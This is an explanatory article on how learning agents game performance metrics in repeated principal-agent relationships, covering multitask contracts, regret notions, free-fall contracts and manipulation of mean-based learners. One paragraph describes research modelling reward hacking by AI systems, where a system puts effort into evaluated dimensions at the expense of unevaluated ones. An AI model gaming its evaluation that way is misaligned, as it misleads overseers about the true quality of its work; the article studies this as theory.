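# How Learning Agents Manipulate Performance Metrics in Repeated Principal-Agent Relationships

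## Metrics, gaming and learning: the basic model

In a principal-agent relationship, one party, the principal, sets rewards, and another, the agent, takes the actions that earn them. Examples include a school board and a teacher, an insurer and a driver, a firm and its sales staff, and a developer and the AI system it trains. The principal usually cannot observe the agent's actions, so she bases pay or punishment on a performance metric, such as test scores, accident reports or sales booked. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. The agent has to make the effort, but the principal gets the result, and effort affects the agent's reward only through the metric.

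An action's true value is what the principal wants from it, and few metrics capture all of that value. Gaming is any action that raises the metric without a matching rise in true value. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to questions on a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) mention the case in a footnote in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which presents the model that the standard theory of gaming builds on.

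That theory assumes an agent that knows the rules and computes its best response to them. Many agents instead learn by trial and error, gradually shifting towards actions that are rewarded, in a relationship that may last hundreds of rounds. Whether gaming becomes a habit or dies out then depends on how they learn. The computed best response is the benchmark for their behaviour.

### The multitask model

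Holmstrom and Milgrom let the agent divide its effort among several tasks, with efforts e₁, e₂ and so on, at a private cost C that depends on all of them. The principal receives a benefit B and sees only noisy signals of the efforts. She pays a fixed wage plus a rate αᵢ for each unit of signal i, and the agent raises each measured effort until the marginal cost of that effort equals αᵢ.

Their leading case is teaching. Basic skills (task 1) show up in a standardised test; curiosity and higher-order thinking (task 2) do not. For a teacher who does not mind risk, the best rate on the test score is

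α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the marginal values of the two kinds of teaching, C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of task 2 rises, and C₁₂ is how much an extra hour on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. When the tasks compete for the teacher's time, C₁₂ is positive, and the second term is the value lost when the bonus draws attention away from thinking skills. If that loss is at least as large as the first term, the best bonus may be zero even when the test measures basic skills perfectly.

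Home remodelling gives a starker result. Suppose a contractor is willing to work some number of hours without incentive pay, and can split them between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care and attention to detail, which she cannot. Suppose also that a job done without care is worthless. Under a fixed wage, the contractor works those hours and splits them as asked. If the homeowner rewards punctuality even slightly, the contractor spends every hour on it and the job is worth nothing. The best contract therefore has no incentive pay, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. This argument depends heavily on the contractor's willingness to do some work for its own sake, because without it the contractor would do no work under a fixed wage.

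George Baker reached a related conclusion in 1992. In his model, the metric reflects the agent's contribution more accurately in some circumstances than in others. The agent puts its effort where it will raise the metric, so the principal does best to weaken the bonus.

Noise in performance metrics does not by itself distort how an agent divides effort among tasks. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2024) analyzes a case where every task has its own noisy but unbiased signal and the principal and agent are both risk-neutral. If doubling all efforts quadruples the agent's cost, the best contract pays half of each task's true value. The agent then supplies half the ideal effort on every task, so the proportions are still right. Distortion occurs when no signal captures some part of the true value, or when a signal measures something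 worthless.

The same prediction has recently reappeared in AI safety, where gaming is usually called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes the quality of an AI system's output by N dimensions, of which the evaluation covers only K. The system behaves as if it gave each covered dimension the weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and each uncovered one (1 − λ)wᵢ, where wᵢ is the principal's weight, rᵢ is the evaluation's weight, and λ is how strongly the evaluation influences behaviour. Because total effort is limited, the uncovered dimensions get less effort than the principal would choose. They have the lowest ratio of the system's weight to the principal's, so if they got more effort than the principal would choose, every other dimension would too, and the total would exceed the budget.

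The companion claim that a covered dimension gets too much effort exactly when rᵢ exceeds wᵢ is wrong as stated, because effort depends on how a weight compares with all the others. For example, suppose three dimensions have true weight 1 and square-root returns to effort, λ is 1/2, and the evaluation weights the first at 10, the second at 1.2 and misses the third. The second dimension is overweighted, yet it gets about 4% of the effort when the principal would want it to get one third. The main result still holds. Wang and Huang are also explicit that they need the system only to behave as if it maximised such an objective, but that assumption needs an argument when the system learns by trial and error.

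### Three actions and one bonus

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-action job small enough to solve by hand. The middle action there is worth 1/2 to the principal. The model here sets that value to zero, which turns the action into gaming, and keeps the same costs and success rates. Each round, the agent idles, games or works, a test returns pass or fail, and the principal pays a bonus b for a pass.

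| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of a pass | True value | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaming | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 | b/2 − 1/6 |
| Working | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | b − 1/2 |

The rest follows the conventions of the standard model in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026). The principal moves first and commits to the bonus. The agent then picks the action that gives it the highest average payoff, and if two actions tie, it takes the one the principal prefers. Payments cannot be negative, a condition called limited liability.

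Each payoff in the last column is linear in b, and the agent chooses the action with the highest payoff. Gaming beats idling when b/2 exceeds 1/6, which means b > 1/3. Working beats gaming when b − 1/2 exceeds b/2 − 1/6, which means b > 2/3. So the agent idles when b is below 1/3, games when b is between 1/3 and 2/3, and works when b is above 2/3.

The principal earns nothing if the bonus b is below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3, she pays for passes that are worth nothing to her and loses b/2 per round. From 2/3 upwards, she keeps 1 − b. Her best fixed bonus is therefore 2/3, and this is the equilibrium benchmark: the agent does not game, and each round the principal earns 1/3 and the agent 1/6. Setting the bonus slightly above 2/3 reduces her payoff only slightly, but setting it slightly below leads the agent to game and drops her payoff from 1/3 to about −1/3.

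The agent does not game at the benchmark, but the option to game still costs the principal money. Without that option, a bonus of 1/2 would be enough to get the agent to work, and the principal would keep 1/2. With it, she keeps 1/6 less, which goes to the agent as the price of its not gaming. Limited liability is part of the reason. If she could fine the agent 1/6 for each failure, a bonus of 1/2 would be enough to prevent gaming, since an agent that works never fails and one that games fails half the time.

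The principal must strengthen the bonus here, because work raises the metric more than gaming does and agents will not work unless they are rewarded for it. But in the remodelling case, gaming is a reason to weaken the bonus. A real principal often does not know which of the two situations she faces.

### What it means to learn without regret

A learning agent does not solve for thresholds. It changes its behaviour in the light of payoffs, and theorists describe how well it does so by comparing what it earned with what it could have earned. Over T rounds, let uₜ(a) be the average payoff that action a would bring in round t, and let aₜ be the action the agent took. Then

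Regret = maxₐ Σₜ ( uₜ(a) − uₜ(aₜ) )

Regret is how much more the agent would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. An agent that games for 100 rounds under a bonus of 0.8 earns 23.3 on average; working would have earned 30, so its regret is 6.7. A no-regret learner's average regret per round goes to zero as T grows. Despite the name, its total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than T.

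Swap regret is a stricter standard. Let π be any rule that replaces each action with some action, perhaps itself:

Swap regret = max over π of Σₜ ( uₜ(π(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ) )

An agent has low swap regret if it could not have gained by replacing every past use of one action with another, for example every round of gaming with idling. Suppose the bonus is 1 for fifty rounds and 0 for the next fifty, and the agent works through the first half and games through the second. It earns 25 and then loses 8.3. The best single action, gaming throughout, would have earned only 8.3, so the agent's regret is negative. But its swap regret is 8.3, because idling in the rounds when it gamed would have avoided that loss.

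*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that this gap disappears when the learner has only two actions. A no-regret learner then has no swap regret either, because swapping the two actions for each other gains exactly the sum of what the two one-way replacements gain. The two standards can differ only when there is a third action, which in the example is gaming.

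The last definition concerns how an agent decides. Write σₜ(a) for the total that action a would have earned so far. A learner is mean-based if there is a number γ, shrinking to zero as T grows, such that

whenever σₜ(a) < σₜ(a′) − γT, the agent plays a with probability at most γ

Such an agent judges each action by its whole record and rarely chooses one that has clearly done worse than another. It gives recent results no more weight than older ones, so when a bonus changes over time, the agent can end up acting on outdated results.

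Many standard algorithms are of this kind. Deng and colleagues name multiplicative weights, follow-the-perturbed-leader and the common variants of EXP3, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) lists online gradient descent as well. No-swap-regret algorithms are more complicated, but a known construction turns any no-regret algorithm into one.

### Two updates by hand

Multiplicative weights keeps a weight for each action and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each weight by exp(η · payoff), where η sets the speed of learning. The no-regret guarantee requires a smaller η for longer horizons, but η = 1 makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

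With a bonus of 0.8, well above the threshold for work, and equal starting weights, the average payoffs are 0 for idling, 0.233 for gaming and 0.3 for working. The weights become 1, 1.263 and 1.350, so the agent now idles with probability 28%, games with 35% and works with 37%. Gaming has become more likely even though the best response to this bonus is to work. Its probability keeps rising, to about 37% after four rounds, as gaming and working both displace idling. It then declines, falling below 1% after about 69 rounds.

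How fast gaming declines depends on the payoff gap between working and gaming, which is b/2 − 1/3. At a bonus of 0.68, just above the benchmark, the gap is a tenth as large and the same decline takes about 690 rounds. Among the contracts that deter gaming, a learner therefore takes longest to stop gaming under the cheapest one.

This rule needs full feedback. Each round the agent must find out what every action would have paid, including the two it did not take, perhaps by watching colleagues who took them. (With very small steps the rule turns into the replicator dynamics, a standard model of how behaviours spread through a population.)

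Reinforcement learning, in which actions followed by higher reward become more likely, can work with much less information. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, proposed one of the simplest such rules. The agent keeps a propensity for each action and chooses each with probability proportional to its propensity. After each round, it adds its payoff to the propensity of the action it played and leaves the others unchanged. It sees only the payoff of the action it played, which theorists call bandit feedback.

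If the agent starts with a propensity of 1 for each action and the bonus is again 0.8, gaming and passing yields a payoff of 0.8 − 1/6, or 0.63, and raises the probability of gaming from 33% to 45%. Working would yield 0.3 and raise the probability of working from 33% to only 39%. Gaming and failing would lose 1/6 and lower the probability of gaming to 29%. (A long run of failures would push the propensity below zero, so in practice the rule needs payoffs measured from some floor.) Working has the higher average payoff, but one successful attempt at gaming reinforces gaming more than one round of work reinforces working.

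Early luck also affects behavior more than late luck. Once the propensities add up to 100, the same lucky pass moves the probability of gaming by less than half a percentage point. Roth and Erev wanted this property because psychologists find that learning curves in people and animals start steep and then flatten. They chose the rule because it fits such regularities, not for any regret guarantee.

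In their data, subjects played each of several games ten times against changing opponents. In a market game, play reached the equilibrium in all four countries studied. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing, the most common demand in the United States and Slovenia was still an even split in the tenth round, far from the near-total share that equilibrium theory gives the proposer. Simple learning rules reproduced both patterns, including rules that would lead to different outcomes in the long run. Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, later gathered every experiment they could find with at least a hundred periods and a unique equilibrium in which players randomise. A reinforcement model with one parameter predicted behaviour better than the equilibrium did. None of these games involved gaming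 a metric, but the results are reason enough to study how behaviour changes during learning as well as where it eventually settles.

### Where learning can end up

Under a fixed bonus b above 2/3, the no-regret property is enough to make gaming die out over time. Each round of gaming earns the agent b/2 − 1/3 less than working would. The share of rounds in which it games therefore cannot exceed its average regret divided by that gap, and it goes to zero as average regret does. Guruganesh and colleagues use this argument to show that a no-regret agent facing a fixed contract plays only best responses in the limit.

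The bound weakens as the gap shrinks. An average regret of 0.01 per round caps gaming at 15% of rounds when the bonus is 0.8, but puts no cap on it when the bonus is 0.68. At exactly 2/3 the gap is zero, so the agent can game in every round without any regret. A one-shot calculation can safely assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, but a learning agent has no reason to do so, and a careful principal therefore pays slightly more than 2/3.

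If the principal also adjusts, the agent no longer has a fixed target, and the general theorems concern averages over time. These theorems use three notions of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's choice is a best response to the other's, and the two sides randomise independently if they randomise at all. A correlated equilibrium is a joint pattern of play, such as "high bonus with work, low bonus with idling", in which neither side could gain by replacing every use of one action with another. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that neither side could gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the coarse notion is the least restrictive.

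The two weaker equilibrium notions correspond to the two kinds of regret. As Deng and colleagues summarise the known results, when all players have vanishing regret, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and when all have vanishing swap regret, it approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, vanishing regret is enough for the average strategies to approach a Nash equilibrium. The hundred-round record with the bonus of 1 and then 0 satisfies the agent's condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium but not for a correlated equilibrium.

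A theorem about an agent's average rate of gaming over time does not show whether the agent has stopped gaming, which matters a great deal to the principal. Suppose one agent tosses a coin each round to choose between gaming and working, a second alternates between the two, and a third games for five hundred rounds and then works for five hundred. All three game in about half of the thousand rounds, but only the third has stopped.

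Moreover, none of the three equilibrium notions describes the benchmark. The bonus of 2/3 is the principal's part of a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side commits first and the other responds. If both sides choose simultaneously, the principal can't commit, and she saves money by paying nothing, whatever the agent does. She therefore pays nothing in any coarse correlated equilibrium of that game, and an agent that is never paid does best to idle. Vanishing regret on both sides would thus eliminate work as well as gaming.

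### Stable gaming, and three ways to compete it away

Gaming is stable if it persists while the agent goes on learning and returns after small disturbances. Three fixed bonuses show why both conditions matter. At 0.8, gaming may last for dozens of rounds, but it eventually dies out. At exactly 2/3, it can last for ever, but if a scare or a new manager shifts the agent towards work, the agent doesn't shift back. At 1/2, gaming is stable. It earns the agent 1/12 a round, while working and idling earn nothing, and it returns even after a large disturbance. For example, if a spell of close supervision leaves the agent nine times as likely to work as to game, then under multiplicative weights with η = 1, the two become equally likely again about 26 rounds after the supervision ends.

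Economists often say that a distortion will be "competed away", meaning that competition or experience will correct it. Applied to gaming, the phrase has three meanings, and a claim that is true under one can be false under the others.

The behaviour itself may disappear. A principal who raises the bonus from 1/2 to 0.8 and waits will see this happen.

Gaming may continue even after it stops being profitable. Suppose many would-be agents compete for the job and bid the bonus down to 1/3. A gamer now collects 1/6 on average and spends 1/6, so it does no better than an idler. But it also has no reason to stop, so the principal keeps paying an average of 1/6 a round for worthless passes.

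Observers may instead learn to discount the metric so that it no longer misleads anyone, but gaming still wastes effort and lowers the principal's profit. Suppose the bonus is 2/3, which makes agents indifferent between working and gaming, and half of a hundred agents game. On average, 75 agents pass and 50 have done the work, so an outsider who counts each pass as two-thirds of a job gets the total right. Each gamer still expends 1/6 in effort per round and nets 1/6, the same as a worker. The principal also knows the total, but she pays 50 in bonuses for work worth 50 and keeps nothing, compared with 33 in the benchmark.

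## Theorems about a no-regret agent facing a changing contract

Under a fixed bonus above 2/3, an agent with vanishing regret eventually stops gaming. But contracts change when budgets shrink or managers move on, and a principal who notices gaming will often raise the bonus or withdraw it. An agent that computes its best response adjusts at once, while a learning agent still judges its actions partly by what they earned under the old contract. A strategic principal can exploit this lag. The lag can also prolong gaming after she has corrected the incentive that caused it.

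### Paying first and stopping later

Guruganesh and colleagues let the principal offer a different contract in each of T rounds. She knows the job and the number of rounds, and that the agent is a mean-based learner, which chooses actions based on their total past payoffs. Each contract is linear, so the agent receives a share α of whatever the principal earns.

The three-action job is adapted from their worked example. In the original, every success is worth 1 to the principal, so the middle action is low effort rather than gaming. Two fixed contracts are equally good for her, each earning T/3 in total. Paying the agent 2/3 of each success gets high effort and leaves her 1/3 a round. Paying 1/3 gets low effort, which succeeds half the time, so she keeps 2/3 of each success and again averages 1/3 a round.

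The principal can do better by changing the contract halfway. She offers slightly more than 2/3 for the first T/2 rounds and nothing after that. In the first half the agent makes high effort and earns 1/6 a round, so at the switch high effort has a cumulative payoff of about T/12. Low effort would have earned the same, and idling would have earned zero. Once the pay stops, each round lowers the cumulative payoff of high effort by its cost, 1/2, and that of low effort by only 1/6. High effort falls behind low effort almost immediately, but low effort stays ahead of idling until its cumulative payoff reaches zero, which takes the remaining T/2 rounds. The principal therefore gets T/2 × 1/3 from the first half and T/2 × 1/2 from the second. Her total is 5T/12, a quarter more than T/3.

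The agent earns zero overall because it loses in the second half what it earned in the first. It still has no regret, because idling or low effort throughout would also have earned zero, and high effort throughout would have lost T/6.

Whether the schedule does harm overall depends on which fixed contract it is compared with. Compared with a fixed share of 2/3, the agent loses T/6 and the principal gains only T/12, so half of what the agent loses goes to no one. Compared with a fixed share of 1/3, which also leaves the agent with nothing, the schedule leaves neither party worse off and raises their combined payoff by a quarter.

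The trick was known before it was applied to contracts. *Mean-based algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) describes a version from auctions, where a seller lures a mean-based bidder with low prices and then raises them. The bidder keeps bidding high because high bids did well in earlier rounds.

### Why the pay should stop all at once

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that a principal using linear contracts can do no better than to offer a single contract for some number of rounds and then pay nothing. They call this a free-fall contract because the agent drops through successively lower-effort actions once the pay stops.

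The proof starts from the fact that a mean-based agent responds approximately to the average share offered so far. In the example, it changes its action when that average crosses 2/3 or 1/3. So if the principal varies the share while the agent sticks to one action, she can offer the average of those shares instead without changing anyone's behaviour or total payoff. The average also moves gradually, so the agent can't skip an action on its way up or down.

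The principal never gains by letting the agent switch from a less productive action to a more productive one. When the agent switches, the average share offered so far equals the threshold between the two actions. She could have offered slightly more than that share from the start of the period and had the more productive action throughout for almost the same pay. So she should only let the agent move from more productive actions to less productive ones. Any pay she offers during that decline is more useful at the beginning, where it keeps the agent at the more productive action for longer. Once she has moved all of it there, she offers a single contract and then pays zero.

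The principal can then find the best schedule just by comparing pairs of the agent's thresholds, because the average share should start at one threshold and end at the same or a lower one.

The result extends to jobs with many possible outcomes if the principal only scales one pay scheme up and down, but it fails without that restriction. Using a computer search, Guruganesh and colleagues found a job with four actions and four outcomes in which the best free-fall contract earns at most 0.753 per round and a more elaborate schedule earns at least 0.764. They left open whether any algorithm can find the best unrestricted schedule.

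### Shared gains and an uncertain end date

Against a free-fall contract, a mean-based agent earns in total what its best action would have earned under the average contract over the whole relationship. The agent therefore gains from a changing contract when the average share is higher than the fixed share the principal would otherwise have chosen.

Changing the contract over time can leave both the principal and the agent better off than the principal's best fixed contract. Guruganesh and colleagues construct a job with n actions, each worth twice as much as the one below it, and set the costs so that the principal earns nearly the same from every fixed contract while the agent earns more under the generous ones. A stingy contract is the principal's best fixed choice by a tiny margin. If she can change the contract over time, she starts with a generous one, lets the agent fall partway down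 the list of actions, and collects the output of the actions it passes through. As n grows, the joint gain over the fixed contract grows in proportion to n, and the agent's gain in proportion to log n. The effect survives small changes to the numbers, though the job is plainly built to produce it.

All of this requires the principal to know when the relationship will end. In the worked example, if the relationship ends at T/2, she has earned only as much as she would have under the fixed contract. If it continues past T and she keeps paying nothing, the agent idles, her total stays at 5T/12, and the fixed contract's total overtakes hers at 5T/4.

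Guruganesh and colleagues ask what she can guarantee if she knows only that the end will come somewhere between a shortest horizon and one γ times as long. Their proof treats the good record that past pay has built up as a stock. To stay ahead of the fixed contract she has to keep drawing it down, and it is finite. She cannot stay ahead by a fraction ε at every possible end date once γ exceeds

exp( ψ / (ε · U\*) )

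where U\* is her payoff per round under the best fixed contract, and ψ is the agent's expected output added up over all shares from zero to the highest threshold. In the worked example ψ is 1/6 and U\* is 1/3. A 20% advantage is therefore impossible once the longest horizon is about 12 times the shortest, and a 10% advantage once it is about 150 times the shortest. These are outer limits, and the advantage may fail much sooner. Some small advantage survives for every γ, provided that a known horizon would give her one.

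### Why an agent with low swap regret is safe

In the worked example, the agent exerts low effort for T/2 unpaid rounds. Idling in all of those rounds instead would have saved it T/12. Its swap regret is therefore proportional to T, so an agent with vanishing swap regret could not have behaved this way.

The general argument works by grouping the rounds by the agent's action and averaging the contracts within each group. If swap regret is negligible, the action a played in a group must be close to a best response to that group's average contract, because otherwise the agent would have gained by replacing a with another action throughout the group. The principal's payoff in those rounds is the same as if she had offered the average contract each time. U\* is by definition the most she can get from any contract to which the agent best-responds, so she gets no more than U\* from each group.

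*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews this contrast as a general fact about games in which one side moves first. No-swap-regret algorithms prevent the manipulation that ordinary no-regret algorithms allow. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) calls an algorithm non-manipulable if the opponent, whatever it wants, can never do better by adapting over time than by repeating one strategy. For a single learner, a no-regret algorithm has this property if and only if it is also a no-swap-regret algorithm.

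### How close the principal gets to the benchmark

These are statements about the limit. Lin and Chen (2025), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, work out how fast the principal's payoff approaches U\*. Let δ be the agent's average regret per round, or its average swap regret in the second bound. For contracts in which the principal's expected reward is at most R, they show that

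- against any no-regret agent, one fixed contract earns her at least U\* − 4R · √(δ/G) a round;
- against a no-swap-regret agent, no strategy earns her more than U\* + R · δ/G a round.

G measures how clearly the principal can single out each action. For every action, there must be some contract under which it beats all the others by at least G. In the three-action job, the middle action is the hardest to single out. Its margin is largest at a bonus of 1/2, where it beats both alternatives by 1/12, so G is 1/12. If the agent's average swap regret is 0.001, the principal can exceed the benchmark by at most 0.012 a round.

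The proof reduces the learning problem to a single-round problem. If the principal repeats one contract, the agent's play over all T rounds is equivalent to one randomised choice that falls short of the best response by δ on average. By the sorting argument above, a no-swap-regret agent comes within δ of a best response even when the contract varies. It remains to bound how much an almost-best response can change the principal's payoff. For the upper bound, Lin and Chen take an action that falls short of the best by δ and mix into the contract a small weight, at most δ/G, of another contract under which that action is strictly best. The action is then an exact best response to the mixed contract, so that contract earns her at most U\*. The original contract differs from it only slightly, so it can't earn her much more.

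The floor on the principal's payoff is looser than the ceiling because it contains a square root. In the job where gaming is worthless to her, suppose she pays 2/3 + x. Work then beats gaming by x/2 a round, so the agent can game in at most a share 2δ/x of the rounds, and each of those rounds costs her about 2/3. A larger x costs more in bonuses, and a smaller x leaves room for more gaming. Her worst-case loss is roughly x + 4δ/(3x), which is smallest when x is √(4δ/3). At that x, the loss is proportional to √δ, so cutting regret a hundredfold cuts her loss only about tenfold. With δ at 0.01, she pays about 0.78 and gets at least 0.11 a round, far below the benchmark of 1/3. With δ at 0.0001, she pays about 0.68 and gets at least 0.31.

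Such low regret can take a long time to guarantee. For multiplicative weights, Hartline bounds average regret by 2h√(ln k / n), where k is the number of actions, n the number of rounds and h the range of payoffs. With three actions and a range of 1, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 44,000 rounds and to 0.0001 after about 440 million. But the bound covers every possible sequence of payoffs, and under a fixed bonus the algorithm learns much faster than the bound guarantees.

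Lin and Chen point out that the ceiling fails when the agent has private information, as bidders in an auction do. A teacher or a driver usually knows more than the principal does about how much effort good work takes, so even a no-swap-regret agent may not be safe in practice.

### When the middle action is gaming

The lag has different consequences in the job where the middle action is worth nothing. The calculations below apply the mean-based rule to that job as an illustration and are not a published result. The table compares four schedules over T rounds.

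| Bonus | What the agent does | Agent's total | Principal's total if the middle action is worth 1/2 | Principal's total if it is gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 2/3 throughout | Works | T/6 | T/3 | T/3 |
| Just above 2/3 for T/2 rounds, then 0 | Works for T/2, then takes the middle action for T/2 | 0 | 5T/12 | T/6 |
| 1/2 throughout | Takes the middle action | T/12 | T/4 | −T/4 |
| 1/2 for T/2 rounds, then 1 | Takes the middle action for 3T/4, then works for T/4 | T/4 | T/8 | −T/4 |

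In the last row, a principal pays a bonus of 1/2, which rewards gaming, then notices halfway through and doubles it. By then gaming has a cumulative payoff of T/24 and work has zero. At the new bonus, work gains on gaming by 1/6 a round, so the agent keeps gaming for another T/4 rounds. The average bonus gives the same result, since it reaches 2/3, where work and gaming pay equally, only at round 3T/4.

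The delay grows with the time the agent has already spent gaming. An agent that has gamed for 1,000 rounds under a bonus of 1/2 games for about 500 more under a bonus of 1, and for about 1,250 more under a bonus of 0.8, although both bonuses are well above the threshold for work. A principal who looks at the results after 400 rounds will conclude that the higher bonus has failed. Over the T rounds of the table, she loses T/4, the same as if she had left the bonus at 1/2, because she pays twice as much for each worthless pass while she waits.

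A short, very large bonus would work better because the agent responds to the average. A bonus of 10 for about T/112 rounds would raise the average to 2/3, and a bonus just above 2/3 would then keep the agent working. The principal would roughly break even over the T rounds instead of losing T/4.

The stricter standard of low swap regret protects the agent from the principal, but it does not shorten the delay before the agent gives up gaming. Over the 3T/4 rounds of gaming, the agent earns T/8, and it would also have earned T/8 by working in those rounds. It would have gained nothing by replacing every use of gaming with work, so a no-swap-regret agent can behave this way.

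The delay would be shorter if the agent forgot old results. An agent that judges its actions by only the last 100 rounds switches to work after about 33 rounds at a bonus of 1, no matter how long it gamed before. How long gaming continues after its cause is gone therefore depends heavily on how much weight an agent gives to old results, and no theorem can determine that weight for people or firms.

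Under the free-fall contract (second row), the agent works for T/2 rounds and then games without pay until the end. The principal gets T/6 from the first half and nothing from the second, so her total is half of what the fixed bonus would have brought her. The agent gets nothing, having spent T/12 on the unpaid gaming.

The theorem for linear contracts does not cover this case because it assumes a success is worth the same to the principal whichever action produced it, while here a pass is worth 1 if it came from work and nothing if it came from gaming. The extension to scaled pay schemes does apply if we list genuine and worthless passes as separate outcomes with the same bonus, but the best free-fall contract then keeps pay constant.

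No schedule can earn the principal more than T/3, which the fixed bonus already earns her. The agent works only while the average bonus so far is at least 2/3. Each spell of work starts either in the first round or when the average is 2/3, and the average is still at least 2/3 when the spell ends. Over the spell, the principal therefore pays at least 2/3 a round on average and keeps at most 1/3. In all other rounds she gets nothing or pays for worthless passes.

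So a principal who understands that the middle action is gaming has no reason to exploit a mean-based agent, but one who takes the metric at face value thinks she does. She counts every pass as worth 1 and calculates that the free-fall contract will bring her a profit of 5T/12. Her scorecard matches this calculation, showing 3T/4 passes for T/3 in bonuses. She actually receives a value of T/2, so her real profit is T/6.

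Lin and Chen's bounds apply to this job. They assume only that each side's payoff is linear in the payments for any given action, so they hold however the true value relates to the metric.

### Would an agent choose to learn this way?

A mean-based agent can lose everything it has earned, but people still use them, partly because many standard algorithms are mean-based. An agent can protect itself with an algorithm that has low swap regret, and this weakens its regret bound only modestly. In the bounds that Lin and Chen collect, the best swap regret for an agent with k actions grows as k√T, and the best ordinary regret grows as √(kT). With three actions, the swap regret bound is larger by a factor of about 1.7.

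Guruganesh and colleagues give a more interesting reason, which is that the weaker guarantee can allow outcomes that are better for both sides. In the jobs where both gain from a changing contract, an agent with low swap regret would have limited the principal to what her best fixed contract earns, and would itself have earned less. But the agent is taking a gamble, because the same learning rule leaves it with nothing in the worked example, and it may not know which kind of job it has.

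Collina and colleagues argue for the safer choice, an algorithm that nobody can manipulate, because it simplifies the agent's task. An agent often does not know what the principal wants. If it uses such an algorithm, the principal has no reason to vary the contract, so the agent's task stays stable and predictable.

The owner of a learning agent can also manipulate it by misreporting their own preferences to it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people who each enter their preferences into software that then plays a repeated game for them by minimising regret. Honest reporting is often not the owner's best policy, even though the software optimises for whatever the owner enters, because what one agent does changes what the others learn to do.

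In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, two firms use learning software to choose how much to produce, and each has a true cost of 1/2 per unit. If both report their costs honestly to their software, each earns 1/36. If one firm reports a cost of 3/8 instead, its software overproduces, the rival's software learns to cut back, and the misreporting firm's profit rises to 1/32. When both firms misreport, they settle on reports of 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each. In other games, both owners gain from misreporting. Kolumbus and Nisan also show that even an owner whose software has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do, gains from misreporting whenever committing first to another strategy would give a higher payoff.

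In the job with gaming, the same idea favours an agent's owner who overstates the cost of work. Suppose the owner enters 0.6 instead of 0.5. The software now works only for a bonus above about 0.87. A principal who knows how the software responds does best to pay that, since she still keeps 0.13 a round and would otherwise get nothing. The owner earns 0.37 a round instead of 0.17. As the reported cost approaches 2/3, the required bonus approaches 1 and the owner captures nearly everything the job produces. This strategy depends on the threat of gaming, which the software need never carry out for long.

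### Other learners, and several learners at once

*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies learners that use follow-the-regularised-leader, a large family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights and online gradient descent. It asks how much an opponent who knows the learner's update rule can win beyond the value of a zero-sum game.

A slow learner loses because it takes time to drop its bad actions. Against an opponent who repeats one safe strategy, the loss is of order N/η, where N is the number of actions that are not best responses and η is the learning speed. In the three-action job, for example, multiplicative weights takes about ten times as long to stop gaming when the learning speed is a tenth as high. A fast learner can lose to an opponent who alternates between strategies, because it keeps adjusting to the last change. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis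 show that in random games this loss is of order ηT with high probability. The learner does best by setting η to order 1/√T, which balances the two losses and makes the total of order √T.

That loss, averaged per round, approaches zero as T grows. In a zero-sum game, the opponent can win at most the game's value plus the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner is safe in the long run. Contracts aren't zero-sum, which is why the principal in the worked example can gain an amount proportional to T.

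Algorithms in the family also differ in how completely they abandon an action. Online gradient descent can drop a bad action altogether after a finite time, while multiplicative weights only makes it less and less frequent. An agent using multiplicative weights therefore never completely stops gaming, even under a contract that deters gaming.

Durmann and Kleber prove that when an agent has bandit feedback and does not know the horizon, the threshold γ in the mean-based definition cannot shrink faster than 1/√t. The agent can reliably reject gaming only once this threshold is smaller than the gap between gaming and work. Moving the bonus from 0.8 to 0.68 makes that gap ten times smaller, so the time needed for a guarantee grows about a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for multiplicative weights with full feedback. The algorithms that Durmann and Kleber test do slightly worse than standard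 no-regret methods. They also show that some bandit algorithms are both mean-based and no-regret. Not every mean-based algorithm is no-regret, however. A rule that always plays the action with the best record is mean-based, but it is deterministic, and Hartline shows that every deterministic algorithm has regret that fails to vanish in the worst case.

Collina and colleagues show that low swap regret does not automatically protect agents when a principal deals with several of them, as most principals do. If every seller on an online marketplace uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, the owner may still gain by varying her strategy over time. Sellers could prevent this by sharing private random numbers and acting as a single learner, but competitors may not trust one another enough to do so, and regulators often restrict what they may share. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that restore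 the protection without shared randomness, provided that all the sellers adopt them. These algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in each round, which no known method can do efficiently in general, and the researchers prove that this burden is unavoidable under a standard assumption about computational complexity.

### Principals who do not know the agent's payoffs

The results so far assume that the principal knows what each action costs the agent. If she doesn't, she must find the thresholds by trial. Dütting and colleagues report that when agents best-respond in every round, she can learn the best linear contract over S rounds with total regret of order S^(2/3), and that no method can improve on that rate. It helps that she can err on the high side, because offering slightly more than the best share costs her only the excess.

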